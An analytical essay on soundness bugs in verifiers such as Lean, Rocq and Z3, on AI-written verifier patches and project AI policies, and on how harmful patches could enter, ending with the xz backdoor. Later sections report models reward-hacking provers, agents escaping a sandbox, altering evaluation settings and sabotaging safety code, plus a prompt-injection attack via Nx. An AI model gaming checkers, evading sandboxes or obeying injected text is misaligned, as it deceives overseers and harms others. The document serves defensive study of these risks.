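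Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing step.

The flaw, bug 14576, was in the kernel's translation of nested inductive types. It depended on phantom parameters, which are inputs to a type that none of its stored data mentions. Here is a harmless example:

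```
inductive Tagged (α : Type) (b : Bool) where
  | mk : α → Tagged α b
```

A value of `Tagged` stores an item of type `α`. The parameter `b` is only a label. The failure went as follows.

1. Somebody submitted a definition in which the new type appeared inside another type that had a phantom parameter.
2. As usual, the kernel replaced the nested part with an auxiliary type.
3. The phantom argument did not occur in the auxiliary type, so it vanished at this step.
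4. The kernel checked the auxiliary type and never looked at the argument that had vanished.
5. It then accepted the original definition, in which that argument could be nonsense. A proof of False could be built on top of it.

Lean's front end, which processes ordinary typed definitions, does check these arguments, so an honest user would not have hit the bug. However, a metaprogram can bypass the front end. De Moura rejected suggestions to restrict metaprograms because an attacker could also write compiled files directly.

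The external checker nanoda examined the argument that Lean skipped, but it had a different bug in how it checked expressions that extract a field from a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it about a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar's proof passed the older version of nanoda because that version wrongly accepted the argument that Lean never inspected. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner hypothesized that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available.

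lean4lean, the other main external checker, accepted the proof for a simpler reason. Its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's code, and the flaw came along with it. Mario Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean, is also proving it correct, but the proof had not yet reached inductive types. De Moura expects that finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a short proof of False and reported it. De Moura had a fix ready an hour later, and Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. A release with the fix is dated the same day. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that this bug, unlike 14484, could be exploited even against people using `comparator`. The bug therefore bypassed Lean's recommended protection against dishonest proofs, except for people who also ran an up-to-date nanoda. The public `comparator`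 site now runs nanoda by default.

The faulty code handles nested inductives. In a December 2021 forum thread, Carneiro had already called these the "biggest new thing" among the changes to Lean 4's kernel, and said that understanding them was key to an earlier problem. Breitner (2024), who reviewed the fix two years later, wrote in *nested inductives in the kernel* that he had thought the kernel did not handle nested types at all.

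Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, brought the case to an open-source security mailing list. He had built his own proof that 0 = 1, for which Lean reported no axioms. He also pointed out that Lean had no security policy and had not enabled GitHub's private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Operating system and browser projects have long had both. The bug entered the public catalogue of security flaws on 20 August as VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026).

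### The bug hunt that followed

Brossard quotes de Moura's comment on the Collatz bug: "This is going to keep happening." Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and they found six more programming mistakes. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 classify three as soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness issue. The other two had no known effect on soundness. Only one of the three soundness bugs could get past `comparator`, and nanoda caught all six mistakes.

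Version 4.33.0 came out on 10 August with these fixes, the earlier two and several extra checks, but it still contained another soundness bug. To save time, the kernel recorded which expressions it had already found to be equal and chained these results together, although Lean's equality test was not transitive at the time. Whether the shortcut applied depended on how the kernel happened to index its records, so the same comparison could succeed at one moment and fail at another. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, part of a public collection of test cases for Lean checkers, traces the bug back at least to version 4.28.0. The repair replaced the record with one that does not depend on order.

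On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem covering the whole bug hunt. By October he was describing AI agents as very effective at finding vulnerabilities in the kernel, and the Lean team had added checkers that had machine-checked proofs of their own.

In December, Breitner described the year's discoveries as a short spike that also affected other proof assistants. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unprompted, only "publicity stunts" arranged to look that way. His observation is reassuring about how often agents cheat today, but it is little evidence of how agents would behave if trained for longer against a checker with such a bug. Nobody has published a systematic search for such behaviour.

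### When the kernel is right and something else is wrong

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits in a screenshot. The problem was in a library function that extracts part of a string. The company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* stresses that the kernel was not at fault.

Lean has a logical definition of this function, which the kernel uses in proofs, and a fast compiled version, which runs when a program calls the function. The two should always agree. But when called to extract a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the logical version returned an empty string and the compiled version returned the whole original string. A user could then prove by ordinary reasoning that the piece was empty, and prove by running the compiled code that it was not.

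Lean allows proofs of the second kind through a feature called `native_decide`, which treats the result of compiled code as an axiom. This axiom appears in the list of axioms behind the false theorem, whereas the list for Brossard's 0 = 1 was empty. A user who read the list, as Lean advises, would have caught the Fermat proof but not the kernel bug. The team merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

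Gopinathan had already found another fault outside the kernel in April. His blog, kirancodes.me, describes how he used Claude to test lean-zip, the AI-written version of zlib that comes with a proof of correctness. Over 105 million runs, the application code produced no memory errors, according to the passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). The tests did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was a buffer overflow, in which Lean's runtime, which the proof checker also relies on, wrote past the end of a block of memory.

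Rocq has had the same kind of failure. Version 8.13 had two flaws in its virtual machine that could let a proof run arbitrary code, one in floating-point operations and one in arrays. The developers fixed them in separate patch releases and fixed a third, in arrays of floating-point numbers, in 8.14.1.

### Could a reviewer have caught them?

About a third of the entries in Rocq's list identify the change that introduced the bug, while Lean's notes identify only the repairs. The last column below is therefore a judgement based on what developers have published about each flaw, not an experimental result.

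| Bug | Kind | What a reviewer had to notice | Visible in the patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 14484 | Missing check | The kernel applied a rule to two kinds of declaration but not to a third | Probably |
| Lean 14576 (Collatz) | Missing check | An argument vanished before the kernel checked it | To a specialist |
| Rocq's guard checker, 2026 | Missing check | Some recursive calls escaped the test | To a specialist |
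| Rocq's large-number multiplication | Arithmetic | Results were wrong on 32-bit machines | Perhaps, but a test would be quicker |
| Rocq's comparison of function types | Wrong comparison | The code compared the wrong parts | Yes |
| Rocq's universe setting | Module system | One of two copies stayed switched off | If the reviewer also read the surrounding code |
| Lean's record of equal expressions | Optimisation | The shortcut assumed a property that Lean's equality test lacks | Unlikely |
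| Lean's string function | Runtime | Two versions disagreed on extreme inputs | Yes, by comparing them |

Bug 14484 is the one that review was most likely to catch. The kernel checked that the bodies of definitions and theorems contained no undefined variables, but it lacked the same check for opaque declarations, whose bodies Lean hides from later proofs. A reviewer who compared the three cases had a good chance of noticing the missing check.

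The Collatz bug was harder to see because it was a missing check, and a patch doesn't show lines that nobody wrote. Porting code to another language requires closer reading than most reviews do, yet the flaw survived the port to lean4lean. Chris Bailey's independent implementation, nanoda, did have the check, so in this case rewriting the component independently was a better test than reading it.

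Review still helped with the repair. While the fix for 14576 was under discussion, Arthur Adjedj pointed out a related case it did not cover. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* records that nobody has derived False from that case, so the test lets a checker accept or reject it. The Lean team added a stricter check anyway. Adjedj had an advantage over the original reviewers because the bug report had already shown which few lines to examine.

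Reviewers would have missed other bugs even if they had read the patch perfectly. In 2002 Rocq's developers added axioms about real numbers to the library that contradicted a rule of the logic at the time. They removed the rule in 2004. A library for sets conflicted with the guard condition from its introduction in the 1990s until a repair in 2014. In both cases each part looked reasonable by itself, and a reviewer would have needed to prove something about the combination to find the conflict.

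Visible mistakes can also go undiscovered. Anyone who understood the native machine could have seen that it compared the wrong parts of two function types, but the bug remained through more than ten major versions. AI systems may change this because they can reread old code with little effort. Trail of Bits came across the string flaw while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. The flaw was in a function that had behaved this way in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

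## How much verifier code does AI already write, and under what rules?

AI systems now write a visible share of new verifier code, as well as rereading old code. Z3 has the clearest public record because GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has its own account there, so anyone can identify its commits (recorded changes to the source code).

### Copilot's changes to Z3

In 38 hours between 12 and 14 July 2026, Z3 (2026) gained 16 commits, 10 of them from Copilot's account.

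| Part of Z3 | Copilot's commits | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Solving code | 4 | Stopped an endless loop, a crash and a wrong example solution; added a shortcut for comparing strings |
| Shared data structures | 1 | Replaced a hash function that slowed down large problems |
| Build and release scripts | 3 | Fixed macOS packaging and an automated job's permissions |
| Documentation | 1 | Added about 35 release notes |
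| Java interface | 1 | Returned the right kind of object |

A mistake in a packaging script breaks a release and somebody notices, but a mistake in solving code can make Z3 return "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution, and the user then takes a false claim as proved. For example, the string shortcut makes Z3 report a contradiction as soon as it finds that a string must sort after one fixed value and before an earlier one. If the code compared those two values incorrectly, Z3 would report contradictions that do not exist.

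The fix for the endless loop shows how fine the margin can be. It concerned `mod`, the remainder after division, and added two simplifications:

1. `mod(a + k*y, y)` becomes `mod(a, y)`. For instance, 17 and 2 leave the same remainder when divided by 5, because 17 is 2 plus three fives.
2. `mod(mod(x, y), y)` becomes `mod(x, y)`, since taking the remainder a second time changes nothing.

Both rules hold for nonzero divisors, but solvers also have to handle division by zero, where the remainder can be any value as long as the same inputs always give the same result. The first rule still holds there, because adding `k*0` leaves `a` unchanged. The second fails, because `mod(x, 0)` could be 7 while `mod(7, 0)` is 3. Copilot treated zero as a separate case, without which the patch would have been unsound. However, the patch description lists three regression tests, and the only one for the second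 rule uses the fixed divisor 3, a case Z3 could already handle.

It is unclear who checked this, because none of the ten commit messages names a human reviewer. In January, Copilot's commits often listed Nikolaj Bjorner, one of Z3's main developers, as a co-author, presumably because he had requested the work. The July commits list only the bot. Somebody with merge rights presumably accepted them, and people may have discussed them on the pull request pages (where contributors propose patches), but the commit history does not show whether anyone considered division by zero.

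Counting only the commits from Copilot's own account also understates its role. Between 12 and 14 July, Bjorner and another developer, Lev Nachmanson, made six commits that list Copilot as co-author, and all six changed solving code. That is more commits to solving code than Copilot made from its own account, although the co-author credit does not show how much of each patch Copilot wrote.

Two of these six had much broader tests than those described in Copilot's own patches. To test a new divisibility rule, Z3's developers compared two of Z3's arithmetic solvers on 350 random formulas and found no disagreement. Nachmanson tested a speed improvement on about 9,000 benchmark problems, and the answers stayed the same except on a few that hit the time limit. Tests on this scale would probably catch a common error but are less likely to catch a rare one, such as an error in a special case that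 random formulas seldom reach.

The sample is small, covering only two days in July around the release of version 4.17.0, when packaging and release notes needed attention. Z3 has since reached version 5.4.1, so the proportions may have changed. But the sample shows that AI-written changes reach the code that determines a major solver's answers.

### Agents that run on a schedule

Z3 also has automated jobs, called workflows, that start an AI agent with a written prompt. At the end of July 2026, its workflow folder held 18 of them. Many produce reports on topics such as memory errors, benchmark results or academic papers that cite Z3. Others look for code to simplify, compiler warnings to fix or old issues to process. Eight of the 18 failed that month because Z3's access token for them had expired.

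The experiment began about a year earlier, in August 2025, when Copilot wrote the guide that Z3 (2025) gives to coding agents. The guide's steps are to build the program, run unit tests that take 16 seconds and try a few simple problems, such as finding a whole number greater than 0. It does not mention human review or disclosure, or mark any folder as critical to soundness. A month later, Z3 added the *Daily Backlog Burner* (2025), a prompt that described its agent as "excellent at everything". The agent worked through open issues and could submit draft patches.

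In January 2026, Copilot created the code conventions analyzer, a workflow that looks for outdated C++ style. On 22 January it gained the ability to open pull requests automatically. The next day Z3's developers had it file issues instead, so that a person or another agent had to act on each suggestion. They later removed several kinds of suggestion. Copilot had made 23 of the workflow's 28 commits by mid-June, so the agent wrote most of its own instructions, usually with Bjorner credited as co-author.

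Filing an issue is a safer default than submitting a patch, but the difference is shrinking. On 31 July Copilot changed the workflow that fixes compiler warnings so that its reports on issues include the complete code change, ready for a pull request. If one agent suggests a change and another submits it, a person may not look at it until the merge.

One of Z3's workflows, *Soundness Bug Detector & Reproducer* (2026), dealt directly with soundness. Added in January, it was a prompt for an agent that reproduced reported soundness bugs. The folder had no workflow of that name at the end of July. Bjorner's *remove stale workflows* has since deleted eight files, probably four workflows because each normally has two files.

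### How much AI-written code goes unmarked

There appears to be no comparable count for Lean 4, Rocq, Isabelle, cvc5, the formally verified operating system kernel seL4 or Wasmtime, a sandbox for WebAssembly programs. None of the six appears to have published a rule specifically for AI-written changes to its trusted code either, so an outsider cannot tell from a published policy what extra checks, if any, such changes would get. The projects may still review them. Breitner, for instance, reviews every patch in Lean's kernel renovation, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

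Counting commits marked as AI-written would not reliably show how much code AI wrote, because AI-written commits are not always marked. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a Lean project in quantum complexity theory, language models generated all the code in 2,778 commits. Only 788 of those commits, or 28.4 percent, carried an AI account name or an AI co-author line. The rest looked like human work, although the team was open about how it had produced the code.

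OpenAI's Codex does not sign its commits, so *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of 3,940 pull requests by coding agents, could not measure the share Codex wrote. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how to detect unsigned commits by agents. Until such detection is reliable, counts like the one for Z3 are best read as minimums.

AI is also writing entire verifiers. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) describes an SMT solver that a coding agent built with no human-written code. Unlike a patch to Z3, which reaches everyone who upgrades, a new solver gains users only if people choose to trust it.

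### What the written rules require

Several large open-source projects have published rules on AI-written contributions. Two of them, LLVM and Fedora, are close to the trusted base of many verifiers. LLVM's compilers turn C and C++ code into machine code, and Fedora is a Linux distribution that packages Rocq.

LLVM lets contributors use any tool but requires a "human in the loop". Contributors must read and review AI-generated code before asking others to review it, and must be able to answer questions about it. They should label patches with substantial AI content. The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. The project council approved one exception, a bot that uses language models to maintain build files for Bazel, a build tool. This work is similar to Copilot's packaging fixes in Z3, and mistakes in both tend to show up as failed builds.

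LLVM's examples of acceptable contributions include a patch with a proof from Alive2, which the policy calls a "strong signal of value and correctness". Alive2 checks compiler optimisations by sending formulas to Z3. A proof is better evidence than an AI system's assurance, but this one depends on Z3, whose maintainers accept AI-written patches.

Fedora's *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) makes contributors responsible for everything they submit. They must disclose AI use when a significant part of a contribution comes unchanged from an AI tool. AI may help reviewers, but may not be the sole or final judge of a contribution.

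Anyone who submits a patch to the Linux kernel must sign it to legally certify that they have the right to contribute the code. Under the kernel's documentation on coding assistants, AI agents may not add that signature, so a person has to sign and take responsibility. The patch should also name the tool on a separate line.

Other projects ban AI-written code. Gentoo, another Linux distribution, banned it in April 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware and is often used to isolate programs, followed in 2025, mainly because contributors could not be sure of their legal right to submit AI output. QEMU has since been considering whether to relax its blanket ban, according to a news item listed in Feedbagel's *Rust Language Team Proposes LLM Usage Policy for Contributions to rust-lang/rust*.

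The most relevant rule for verifiers comes from Rust, a programming language whose compiler works partly like a verifier. Outside code marked as unsafe, the compiler is supposed to reject any program that could corrupt memory, and a soundness bug would let such a program through. In August, Nelson (2026) announced on the Inside Rust blog, in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, that the compiler, libraries, types, rustdoc and bootstrap teams had adopted a policy for the main repository.

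Under the Rust project's *LLM Usage Policy*, contributors may submit AI-written code if they disclose it and meet five conditions:

- They must find a reviewer who agrees in advance to look at an AI-written patch.
- The patch must be extremely unlikely to cause a soundness bug. Work on internal tools is probably fine, while the trait system, a central part of Rust's type checking, is probably off limits.
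- The code must be at least as good as other code in the project.
- It must come with tests for every edge case that the author or reviewer can think of, even where tests are hard to write.
- The author and the reviewer must both commit to understanding it fully.

The policy exempts members of the Rust organisation from the condition about soundness but strongly discourages them from using the exemption, on the grounds that language models produce plausible code and "soundness is hard to test". It also limits volume. If more than half of the pull requests merged in six weeks are AI-written, the teams stop merging new AI-written ones for at least ten days and until the share falls below half. Z3 would have exceeded that limit if it had kept up its mid-July pace for six weeks.

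| Project | Must a person understand the change? | Disclosure | Rules for newcomers | Extra limit on soundness-critical code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Yes | For substantial AI content | Advice to start small; nobody may use AI on issues set aside for beginners | None |
| Fedora | Contributors must vouch for it | When a significant part is unchanged AI output | None | None |
| Linux | A person must review and sign it | Yes | None | None |
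| Rust's five teams | Yes, both author and reviewer | Yes | Must talk to a reviewer first; closer scrutiny | Yes, except for members |
| Mathlib | Yes | Yes, including which tool and how | Advice to learn to write Lean by hand | None |
| Gentoo, QEMU | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |

Of these projects, only Rust has a rule that depends on how much an AI-written patch could damage soundness. Its policy is therefore the best starting point for a proof kernel, despite the exemption for members.

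### Why Mathlib is stricter than Z3

In March 2026, mathlib's contribution guide said that AI still wrote code far below the library's standard for generality, maintainability and fit with existing code. The guide does not ban AI, but it tells people who don't want to learn to write Lean themselves that their pull requests would take maintainers more effort than they are worth.

This is a judgement about quality. Lean's kernel rejects invalid proofs, so reviewers can concentrate on whether a lemma is general enough or duplicates an existing one. Definitions need closer reading. Mathlib's guide reflects this in a small way, since contributors should not normally label a pull request as easy if it adds or changes a definition.

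A bad patch to Lean's kernel or Z3's solving code is more dangerous than one to Mathlib because it changes which claims the program accepts. Yet Z3's guide for agents has none of the safeguards in Mathlib's detailed policy on AI-written code.

This is probably because the two projects face different problems. Mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025, many from volunteers whom its maintainers may not know. Z3's developers often direct the AI themselves, and they know the code well. An expert who asks for a patch can judge it better than a reviewer who receives one from a stranger. But experts also miss errors, as past kernel bugs show, and an expert who supervises many AI patches a day has less time for each one.

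### What the rules cannot stop

Every rule that treats AI-written code differently depends on knowing which code is AI-written, and contributors can lie about it. The Rust policy states that many of its clauses are unenforceable. Reviewers are not supposed to investigate, because writing style is poor evidence and suspicion tends to fall on people who write English as a second language.

Lying about AI use can make it easier to submit a change. Under the Rust policy, a newcomer who admits to using AI may not submit a change to the trait system, while one who falsely claims to have written the same change by hand faces only the ordinary review. A ban has the same weakness, since it turns away only those who admit to using AI. The required understanding of the code is harder to fake in a conversation, but someone who planted a flaw on purpose would have it.

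The rules were mostly meant to deal with a flood of careless patches, not with saboteurs, who would send careful ones. LLVM's "golden rule" is that a patch should be worth at least the effort of reviewing it. An older copy of the policy lists its sources as Fedora's draft, a post about worthless AI-written security reports in the Python community, and a study of AI's effect on developers' productivity. Nelson gives similar reasons for Rust's policy, which came out when the project had 1,281 open pull requests.

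A verifier's strictest rules would be more robust if they depended on where a patch goes. Contributors can hide who wrote a change, but not which files it touches. If every patch to the kernel or the solving code needs the same demanding review, contributors gain nothing by lying about whether they used AI. This approach would also remove Rust's exemption for members, which leaves a project with little protection against a member who is dishonest or wrong.

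General statistics support treating human and AI patches alike, at least for honest work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that developers reverted commits by the agent Claude Code 32 percent less often than human ones. When a person later fixed a bug in a file, Claude Code had made the previous commit to that file only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. The revert rates varied between agents, and both measures count only problems that somebody noticed. Rocq's faulty comparison of function types went unnoticed for years, so neither measure would have counted it during that time.

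### Why maintainers want the rules anyway

A polished, well-tested patch used to be a sign that someone had put in time and understood the problem, so reviewers were willing to discuss it at length. Nelson's case for the Rust policy is that AI has made this sign unreliable, an argument that holds even if some liars are not caught. Some contributors pasted reviewers' questions into a language model and posted its replies. Others offered as "verification" the output of `git diff --check`, which checks for little more than stray spaces and leftover merge markers.

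Before August, Rust's reviewers closed pull requests under guidelines that newcomers could not see. Now that the rule is published, a contributor who doesn't disclose AI use is knowingly breaking it, and moderators can act without proving bad intent. The policy compares this to banks' money-laundering controls, which also don't catch every offender but make it harder to plead ignorance.

Disclosure also helps reviewers of honest work. Mathlib asks contributors which tool they used because AI makes different mistakes from people, and a reviewer who knows the source can look for its typical mistakes. That would help with kernel patches too. A reviewer of Copilot's `mod` rules, for example, might have asked for a test with division by zero.

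The projects also want to keep enough people who understand the code. LLVM reserves its beginners' issues for human work because newcomers learn the codebase by working on them, and some later become maintainers. Nelson argues that reviewers mostly decide whether a change is a good idea and how the code should develop, which requires a clear picture of the whole. Verifiers already have few people with that understanding, and even Breitner was once unaware of the Lean kernel's code for nested types.

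Rust's teams now label every AI-written pull request to find out whether contributors are learning and coming back. The labels could also help measure error rates per patch, which the bug histories lack. Within a few years, Rust could compare the error rates of human and AI authors for ordinary code. It will have much less data on soundness-critical code, because the policy keeps most AI-written patches out of it.

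## How could a harmful patch get in, and what did the xz backdoor show?

Most projects' rules on AI-written code assume a contributor who means well. A patch that weakens a verifier could come about in four ways:

- Somebody, human or AI, makes an honest mistake.
- A human attacker plants a flaw, perhaps with the help of AI agents.
- An agent plants it for an attacker, who has misled the agent through text it reads or through poisoned training data.
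- A model plants it because the model gains from a weaker checker.

Sabotage and an honest mistake can produce code that looks identical. The Collatz bug was a missing check, and a saboteur who wanted that bug would have left out the same lines. Intent still matters because a saboteur knows where the flaw is and has a use for it, while an honest mistake can stay in the code for years without hurting anyone.

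### Mistakes, attackers and misled agents

Honest mistakes are by far the best-documented way for a harmful patch to get in. As far as anyone has shown, they account for every known soundness bug in Lean and Rocq. For example, according to Lean's release notes, the developers had to repeat one kernel fix in a second file, where a comment already described the correct check.

Nobody has publicly shown that a person planted a flaw in a proof kernel or an SMT solver, so the evidence for human attackers comes from other software. An attacker spent more than two years getting a backdoor into xz, a compression library. In the "hypocrite commits" study, researchers sent deliberately flawed patches to Linux to see whether reviewers would notice.

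AI could give such attackers expertise. Lean's developers have added a test based on a kernel exploit that OpenAI's internal models generated and Daniel Selsam submitted. An attacker with a similar model could keep such an exploit secret. For now, that attacker has little reason to plant a flaw, because searching for an existing one is quicker and leaves no trace in the project's history. Planting one will become more attractive once the developers have found and fixed more of the existing bugs.

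An attacker can also use someone else's coding agent to get a harmful patch in. The agent reads issues, comments and web pages as it works, and a stranger can plant instructions in them, which security researchers call prompt injection. The agent can't always tell these from its user's instructions. In *Open-Source Supply Chain Security*, a lecture at MIT, Russ Cox (2026) described a related case, the "s1ngularity" attack of August 2025. The attackers put a prompt in malicious copies of the build tool Nx to get AI tools on the victim's computer to look for files that might hold passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. This is good evidence that attackers try to use other people's agents, but these attackers wanted secrets and did not try to change anyone's source code.

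A verifier project can have a similar weakness. A stranger could have tried to steer Z3's backlog agent with a carefully worded bug report, although a person would still have had to merge any patch it produced. It appears that no such attempt on a verifier has been reported publicly.

The evidence is weakest for poisoned training data, where an attacker would add text to a model's training material so that the model later writes a certain kind of bug. There appears to be no public case of this leading to a harmful patch in a verifier. A maintainer could not expect to discover the poisoning by questioning the contributor, who would not know about it either.

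### Models that gain from a weaker checker

Training that rewards a model for every accepted proof can also reward it for exploiting flaws in the checker. GasStationManager (2025) pointed out in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a thread on Lean's forum, that the developers would get no warning of this, because a broken checker reports success.

The thread followed the discovery that the model DeepSeek Prover V2 had benefited from a bug in Lean's front end. One of its proofs contained an unfinished step that should have caused an error. Jason Rute, another participant, explained that if Lean drops a theorem, the kernel has nothing to check. He also thought the model might have treated the step as legitimate reasoning. GasStationManager later found that the unfinished step was an attempt to prove something true. So a model can learn to exploit a bug without planning to cheat, because training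 reinforces whatever the checker accepts.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) describes a larger case, which occurred while the team was training a 560-billion-parameter model for the Chinese company Meituan. Around step 80 of training, the model's success rate rose sharply. The team's software checked that Lean accepted each file and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem, and the model had learned to cheat there. The team wrote a stricter check and resumed training from step 80. They then tested both versions of the model on 1,024 problems.

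| Proofs that passed | Model that learned to cheat | Model trained with the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| The original checks | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The stricter check as well | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The stricter check rejected about 71 percent of the cheating model's proofs that the original checks had accepted. It still rejected 29 percent for the retrained model, so the repair reduced the cheating but did not end it. The cheating model also produced far fewer valid proofs, even though it had appeared to improve.

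These cases help to explain why two of Lean's leading developers seem to disagree. De Moura wrote in March 2026 that AI systems in training sometimes exploit implementation bugs, whereas Breitner, who had seen no agent do so unprompted, called the worry "theoretical" in December. De Moura is right about the software around the kernel, as the cases from both provers show, but on the public evidence Breitner appears to be right about the kernel itself. They may also have different behaviour in mind, since Breitner is talking about agents that set out to exploit a bug, and training can also reward a model for exploiting a bug it wasn't looking for.

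The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture does not count against Breitner. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), Ramana Kumar used the bug "cheekily" in launching his company, which works with a verified checker he co-wrote. The same post raises the better question of whether OpenAI deliberately looked for all the kernel bugs it reported, or whether some came up when a model cheated in training. De Moura's account of Selsam's search with a cybersecurity model suggests that the first six came from a deliberate hunt. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how its models came across each bug.

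Exploiting a flaw is also different from writing one into the checker. Outside mathematics, there is more evidence that models interfere with whatever grades them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that hard-code answers to the tests of their work or attack the tests, sometimes after explicit instructions not to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company* says the agents wanted to steal the answers to their task, while METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI says five of the agents also changed evaluation settings on its own research computers.

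The closest parallel to a sabotaged verifier comes from a study Anthropic published in November 2025. When asked to write code for safety research, a model that had learned to cheat in training sometimes undermined the code without being told to. The parallel is close because people use both safety-research code and verifiers to find out whether they can trust an AI system's work.

A later experiment at Anthropic had a different result. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulations, the model then stole credentials, attacked outside companies to get an answer key and tampered with its own reward. The version from before this training never made such unauthorised attacks. But the trained model behaved well when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the team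 found no sabotage of research and no attempt to gain rewards beyond the task at hand.

If that result holds more widely, a model of this kind would do whatever got its current patch accepted, such as making a test pass without fixing the bug, rather than weaken a kernel so that another model could benefit next year. To a reviewer this would look like careless work, and the usual defences would apply. But the two experiments gave conflicting results about sabotage, and neither tested how a model behaves when it patches a verifier, so I would not rely on the more reassuring result.

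Maintainers can't rely on a developer's assurance about its model either. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary evaluations that their model was misaligned. After security incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

### How Jia Tan took over xz

Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, designed the xz file format between 2005 and 2008 with help from others. By 2021 many Linux programs used his compression library, and he was still maintaining it alone, as an unpaid hobby. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox (2024) used emails and code changes to reconstruct the attack that followed, which was carried out under human names.

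On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small configuration file for text editors. A month later, Jia Tan fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, in which the same source always yields an identical program. More patches followed, and even in hindsight the early ones look harmless.

The pressure started in April 2022, when a "Jigar Kumar" complained that one of Jia Tan's patches had still not been accepted, although Collin had accepted four others. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for his slowness and said that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar wrote in June that there would be no progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, then suggested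 that Collin hand part of the project to someone else. By 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. Cox thinks somebody created them to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control.

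By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes without asking. Collin published a release in January 2023, and Jia Tan published the next one in March. Two days later, Jia Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated tests of xz. In June, another newcomer, "Hans Jansen", contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later depended on. Collin reworked the final version himself. He had no obvious reason to object, because the change could have been an innocent optimisation.

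Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch. Most of it was inside binary test files, which people rarely examine. The project's documentation had long said that many such files had no better source code than the files themselves. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Its release files contained a piece of the backdoor that was not in the public repository, so someone who read the whole repository would not have seen all of it.

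In Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin states that Jia Tan created and signed the two affected releases. The signatures correctly identified who had made the files, but they offered no protection because Collin had given that person the right to make them.

Another change from the same week concerned a sandbox. The xz program could use Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do, if a small test during the build found it available. On 28 February Jia Tan introduced a typo that made this test fail on every machine, so the build script always treated Landlock as missing. The project's history lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo. The purpose of the change remains unclear. If the rest of the attack had not been discovered, anyone who found the typo would surely have taken it for an honest mistake.

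### What gave the backdoor away

Soon after the new release, in early March, reports of memory errors in the library began to come from Red Hat's Linux distributions. Jia Tan posted a misleading fix, quietly updated the backdoor and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Hans Jansen then returned and asked Debian, another Linux distribution, to adopt it, and several other unknown people wrote in support. Debian adopted it on 27 March.

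Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database, privately reported the backdoor the next day and went public on 29 March. He measured how long a computer took to refuse a remote login and found that the time had risen from 0.299 to 0.807 seconds (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

Freund was trying to quieten his computer for a performance test when he saw that failed login attempts were using a surprising amount of processor time. He traced this to the xz library and then remembered an odd error in his database tests a few weeks before. People often say that he noticed the half-second delay while logging in, but he corrected that story within hours in a comment posted as andresfreund (2024) under *A backdoor in xz* on the news site LWN. He wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences."

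The attackers were also short of time. In late February a developer proposed removing the link through which the login server loaded xz. The change, which would apparently have defeated the attack, went in on 5 March. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attackers knew it was coming and hurried. With a few more months they might have removed the slowdown and the errors that Freund noticed.

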